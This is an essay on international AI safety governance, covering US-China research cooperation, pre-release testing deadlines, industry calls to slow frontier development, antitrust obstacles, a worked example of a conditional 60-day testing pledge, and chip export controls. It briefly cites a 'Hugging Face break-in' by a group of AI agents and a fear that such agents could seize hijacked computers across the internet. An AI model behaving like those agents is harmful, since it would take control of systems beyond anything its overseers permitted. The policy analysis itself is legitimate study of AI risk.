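In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of its permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to show that the leader in an arms race can help a rival with safety out of self-interest.

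They identify four dangers in doing the same for AI. Joint research could advance AI capabilities in general, help the rival more than the leader, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or give a partner the chance to plant a hidden flaw. One technique that improved safety and capability together is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Bucknall and colleagues then compare four areas of research:

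| Area | Example | Main danger | Suitable for rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | A partner builds in a way to fake compliance | More suitable |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States steer the standards toward their own industries | More suitable |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers for safety experiments | A partner uses them to build more capable AI | Less suitable |
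| Evaluations | Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons | The tests reveal secrets about weapons | Less suitable |

In Bucknall and colleagues' comparison, verification research carries relatively little risk because it mostly confirms what a developer has already claimed, so it teaches a rival little about building better models. Developing verification tools in the open and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw would make a planted weakness harder to hide. The comparison does not estimate benefits, so some of the riskier areas may still be worth pursuing.

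The Center for American Progress wants the United States and China to publish their latest research on alignment and control. It argues that the United States might gain even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could build the methods into open-weight models that people use everywhere. The argument is persuasive for methods that contain an agent, but less so for methods that also make a product more attractive. Publishing also doesn't slow anyone down, and if it makes safety easier to achieve, developers may go faster, as they do in Gan's model.

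### Common tests before release

A common test raises the minimum safety standard only if failing it has consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found this weakness in a proposed framework built around a mandatory evaluation by CAISI, the US government's AI testing center. Under the framework, CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its evaluation deadline.

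Suppose an evaluation takes 20 days, the deadline is 30 days and CAISI has one team. If three companies submit models in the same week, the team would finish testing them on days 20, 40 and 60, so two of the three could go on sale before their tests were complete. A developer in a hurry might prefer to submit its model when the testers are busiest.

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a much stronger version that would let government or licensed private testers block releases and internal training. An American law like this would raise minimum standards for American companies but not for their Chinese competitors.

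The Center for American Progress suggests a US–China working group to explore what Chinese commentators have called "joint testing and possible regulation" of seriously harmful capabilities. The secrecy that makes evaluations hard to share would also make joint testing difficult. The two governments could instead agree on a protocol that sets which capabilities to test, how many days to allow and what counts as failure. Each would then test its own developers' models with its own private questions. This would protect both sides' secrets, but each would need a way to check the other's results.

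### The call to "pace the frontier"

By the summer of 2026, many people at the leading companies wanted to slow down, but not alone. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the staff letter endorsed by OpenAI and Anthropic said the world lacked the tools to pace progress deliberately. The letter asked Washington to support an international effort to develop those tools. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that no company could risk slowing down alone. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)).

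In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) called for slower growth in capabilities but not a halt to training. His reasons were that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

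Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models show many of the problems that researchers need to fix, so he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan begins with outside evaluators who have the same kind of access as employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states, limited to what they could verify.

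Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, quickly agreed with the call for a slowdown. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and Altman promised similar outside oversight, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed within hours. Parekh also reports that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented and Washington called the idea a hoax.

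Agreeing in public is easy, and it doesn't settle who should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei made his proposal. If every company slowed down equally, Anthropic would keep its lead.

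### The antitrust problem

Competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, and a joint slowdown closely resembles such an agreement. On September 18, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, mainly through the public statements of September 12, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

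The plaintiffs object to private agreements among competitors. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Four executives publicly agreeing with an essay probably does not amount to such an agreement, but the suit could still make company lawyers nervous about the detailed talks that a real slowdown would need.

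Amodei had expected this problem. He wrote that the government should mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman replied that safety work did not require one. Both could be right, because comparing safety methods carries much less legal risk than agreeing on release dates.

American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of their effects. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. One Lawfare article suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance placing good-faith safety research in the second group, without any new law. Another warns that even a well-designed joint pause might violate antitrust law.

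*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and proposes another way to structure safety talks. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance. A broad exemption would be dangerous because companies could use a "safety" meeting to divide up customers. A waiver limited to test results, security and the length of a waiting period, with a government official present and public minutes, would make that much harder.

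A law that requires every frontier developer to wait would avoid most of the problem, because a company that obeys it has not made a private deal. It would also cover developers that refused to join a voluntary agreement. But in late September, the Trump administration chose voluntary commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which sets out safety practices for them to follow (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Basu (2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

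### A 60-day promise

This invented example shows when a conditional promise would hold. Halden and Lanhe, a Chinese competitor, finish training comparable models on the same day. Each promises to test its model for 60 days before releasing it or using it for research, as long as the other does the same. Either company stops waiting as soon as it discovers that the other has cheated.

Suppose two companies are racing, and each day of lead gives the leader 1 point and takes 1 point from the other. Each day of testing by either company gives both half a point, because a disaster would hurt both. Without an agreement, neither tests and both score 0.

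| What happens | Halden's score | Lanhe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the promise | 60 | 60 |
| Lanhe cheats and Halden finds out the same day | 0 | 0 |
| Lanhe cheats and Halden finds out after 30 days | −15 | 45 |
| Lanhe cheats and Halden never finds out | −30 | 90 |
| Both keep the promise, but a third developer stays out | 0 | 0 |

If Halden and Lanhe both keep the promise, the 120 days of testing are worth 60 points to each company. If Lanhe cheats and Halden takes 30 days to discover it, Halden's testing during those 30 days is worth 15 points to each, and Lanhe gets another 30 points for its 30-day lead. Lanhe's total of 45 is still less than the 60 it would get by keeping the promise, so a company that accepts these values has no reason to cheat.

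This result depends on how much each side fears an accident. If a day of testing were worth only a quarter of a point, Lanhe would score 30 by keeping the promise and 37.5 by cheating. With detection after 30 days, Lanhe scores higher by cheating whenever a day of testing is worth less than a third of a day's lead. If detection took only 10 days, Lanhe would score higher by keeping the promise even if a day of testing were worth a quarter of a point.

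A public release is obvious the same day, so cheating would mostly mean using a model internally in secret. Evaluators inside both companies could notice that much sooner than an outsider could. Without them, Halden might wait the full 60 days while Lanhe used its model from the start. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has warned about voluntary pauses that nobody can verify, and the honest side loses most from such a pause when its rival cheats in this way.

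A third developer that stays out gains 60 days on both companies. In the table, that loss cancels the benefit of their testing. The loss would matter less if the outsider were a year behind, and much more if it were 45 days behind, because it would then release its model 15 days before either of them. Halden and Lanhe could agree to stop waiting if an outsider gets close, but then how long careful developers could test would depend on the most reckless developer in either country.

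The two governments would therefore be better parties to the promise than the two companies. Washington could require all American frontier developers to wait if Beijing required the same of Chinese ones. These rules would cover outsiders in both countries and avoid the antitrust problem, though each government would have to act against companies it regards as national assets.

### Slowing down at a threshold

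A permanent slowdown gives up benefits even when the danger is low. Governments could instead agree now to slow down later, once measurements show that AI has reached a certain level. They might find this easier to accept before they know which country's companies will reach that level first.

Amodei's November proposals include two measures of this kind. One would block the training or release of models that reach a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. The other is a waiting period before a significantly more capable model can help build its successor. According to Parekh, Reuters reported that Amodei proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic's own experimental wait is 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the company's wait could grow over time.

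A waiting period caps the pace of AI development because each generation of models has to wait before it can help with the next. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. The effect is small while models take many months to build. If a generation takes six months, a 14-day wait slows development by about 7 percent and a 60-day wait slows it by 25 percent. If AI cuts that time to 30 days, a 60-day wait slows development by two thirds.

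Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly short. In Häggström's example, runaway self-improvement needs six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, so the waits would add up to only 84 days, compared with 360 under a 60-day rule. Even these figures assume that older models, which a company may keep using, contribute little during the wait. Häggström compares Amodei's plan to driving a little more slowly through fog near the Grand Canyon, and would rather stop altogether.

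However long the slowdown lasts, the parties have to agree on more than the threshold for starting it. Lawfare cites Anthropic's requirements for a credible pause, which include what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. The last two are easy to neglect, but without a rule for ending the slowdown, each government has reason to fear that the other will declare the danger over as soon as its own companies are ready.

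The Center for American Progress hoped that the September talks would begin this work. It proposed five results, most of which had not appeared by early December:

| Proposed result | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent concerns | Agreed, but not yet known to be working |
| A definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require slowing down | None announced |
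| A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | None announced; there is only the general AI dialogue |
| A joint declaration that research on alignment and control should be public | None announced |
| A presidential statement on loss of control and pacing | None announced |

The governments took up the proposal that restricts their developers least. The definition matters most for a slowdown because the other steps depend on it. The Center for American Progress advises starting with a narrow definition and opening the talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in. That would give officials a real case to classify before they argued about hypothetical ones.

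### Whether a longer lead buys safety

A limit on computing power that both countries accept raises the minimum level of safety for both. One country imposes export controls on the other, so they affect how far ahead the leading country is. People who want safer AI disagree sharply about whether export controls help.

McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations before the May 2026 summit, says Washington can tighten its controls, loosen them and hope that China behaves well after catching up, or wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis. McGuire favors tighter controls and talks limited to safety, and estimates that this could extend an eight-month American lead to 18 or 24 months.

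The estimate is based on China's shortage of chips. McGuire expected Chinese chip production in 2026 to provide computing power for AI equal to only about 2 percent of American firms'. Chinese developers make up some of the difference by buying, renting or smuggling American chips. If Washington stopped them, Beijing would fall further behind and, in McGuire's view, begin to fear American AI more than it feared an agreement. It would also comply with the agreement, because it would expect Washington to use its superior AI to detect cheating.

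Anthropic takes a similar view of chips. Chhabra (2025), speaking for the company, told a Senate hearing that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor in whether China closed the gap. In its essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the American lead to gain time and bargaining power, alongside faster work on verification. Treasury Secretary Bessent also insists on staying ahead of China.

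Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants both export controls on chips and an agreement. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls, since its Chinese competitors would be weaker without American chips, but that doesn't make the argument for them wrong. Mowshowitz supports three bills on chips and exports, the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act.

Critics reply that export controls convince Beijing that Washington wants to hold China down, and that they push Chinese companies to build their own chips and copy American models faster. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can regulate AI by controlling the computing power it needs. It also criticizes the common belief that the first country to reach something like AGI wins. If that belief is wrong, a longer lead matters less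 than supporters of the controls think, and may not justify the added hostility.

In the race model, controls increase safety space only if they lengthen the lead by a larger proportion than they raise enmity, and supporters and critics disagree about whether they do. If controls lengthened the lead from eight months to 18, enmity would have to rise to 2.25 times its previous level to cancel the gain. If they lengthened it only to 10 months, a 25 percent rise would be enough.

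Recent evidence suggests that chip controls slow Chinese developers, at least for now. Moonshot, for example, expected much longer gaps between its releases if the November 19 rule on American chips in overseas data centers cut off all its computing power abroad. Trump and Xi still met the same day, so any harm to diplomacy was not immediate. But Meituan had already trained a model entirely on Chinese chips, and after only a few weeks it is too early to tell whether the new rule will speed up such work.

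A longer national lead also does little for safety if American companies use it to race each other. Anthropic could be 18 months ahead of every Chinese developer and still be only two months ahead of OpenAI. McGuire's policy would make time for safety only if the US government also required its companies to use that time for tests, and much of the administration's approach since September has relied on companies to regulate themselves.

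### What Beijing wants

McGuire's main evidence about Chinese motives comes from the 2024 talks in Geneva. The United States sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, and China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. McGuire concludes that Beijing sees safety talks mainly as a way to get technology.

The Center for American Progress gives a more hopeful account, also based on self-interest. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an AI system that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. The party probably thinks it has its own developers under control and worries more about an American company rushing out a new model. When Xi launched China's World AI Cooperation Organization, he said AI must always remain under human control, although his support for open AI models got more attention.

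Shortly before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post with two principles that many observers took to be China's conditions. It said that negotiators should distinguish a "genuine security threat" from ordinary technological competition, and that Washington should first show that its rules bind American companies, including through outside audits. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met the second condition. This assessment seems generous, because the federal testing framework is secret and the audits it cites, under an Illinois law, do not begin until January 2028. Publishing the framework would be an easy way for Washington to address that condition.

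These accounts of Beijing's motives are compatible. A government can fear losing control of AI and also want better chips, just as Washington fears an accident and wants to stay ahead. A more revealing test would be whether Beijing accepts rules that hold back its own developers. The incident channel doesn't test this, because it restricts nobody's models.

China's draft export controls of October 16 might let rivals slow down. AsiaOne reported that they cover 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, and that the commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, companies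 must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

Beijing could use these rules to protect Chinese technology or to pressure foreign customers, as Washington does with chips. It could also use them to hold back a dangerous open-weight model before anyone abroad downloads it. Refusing a license to a popular Chinese model that had failed a safety test would be much better evidence of its intentions than a speech.
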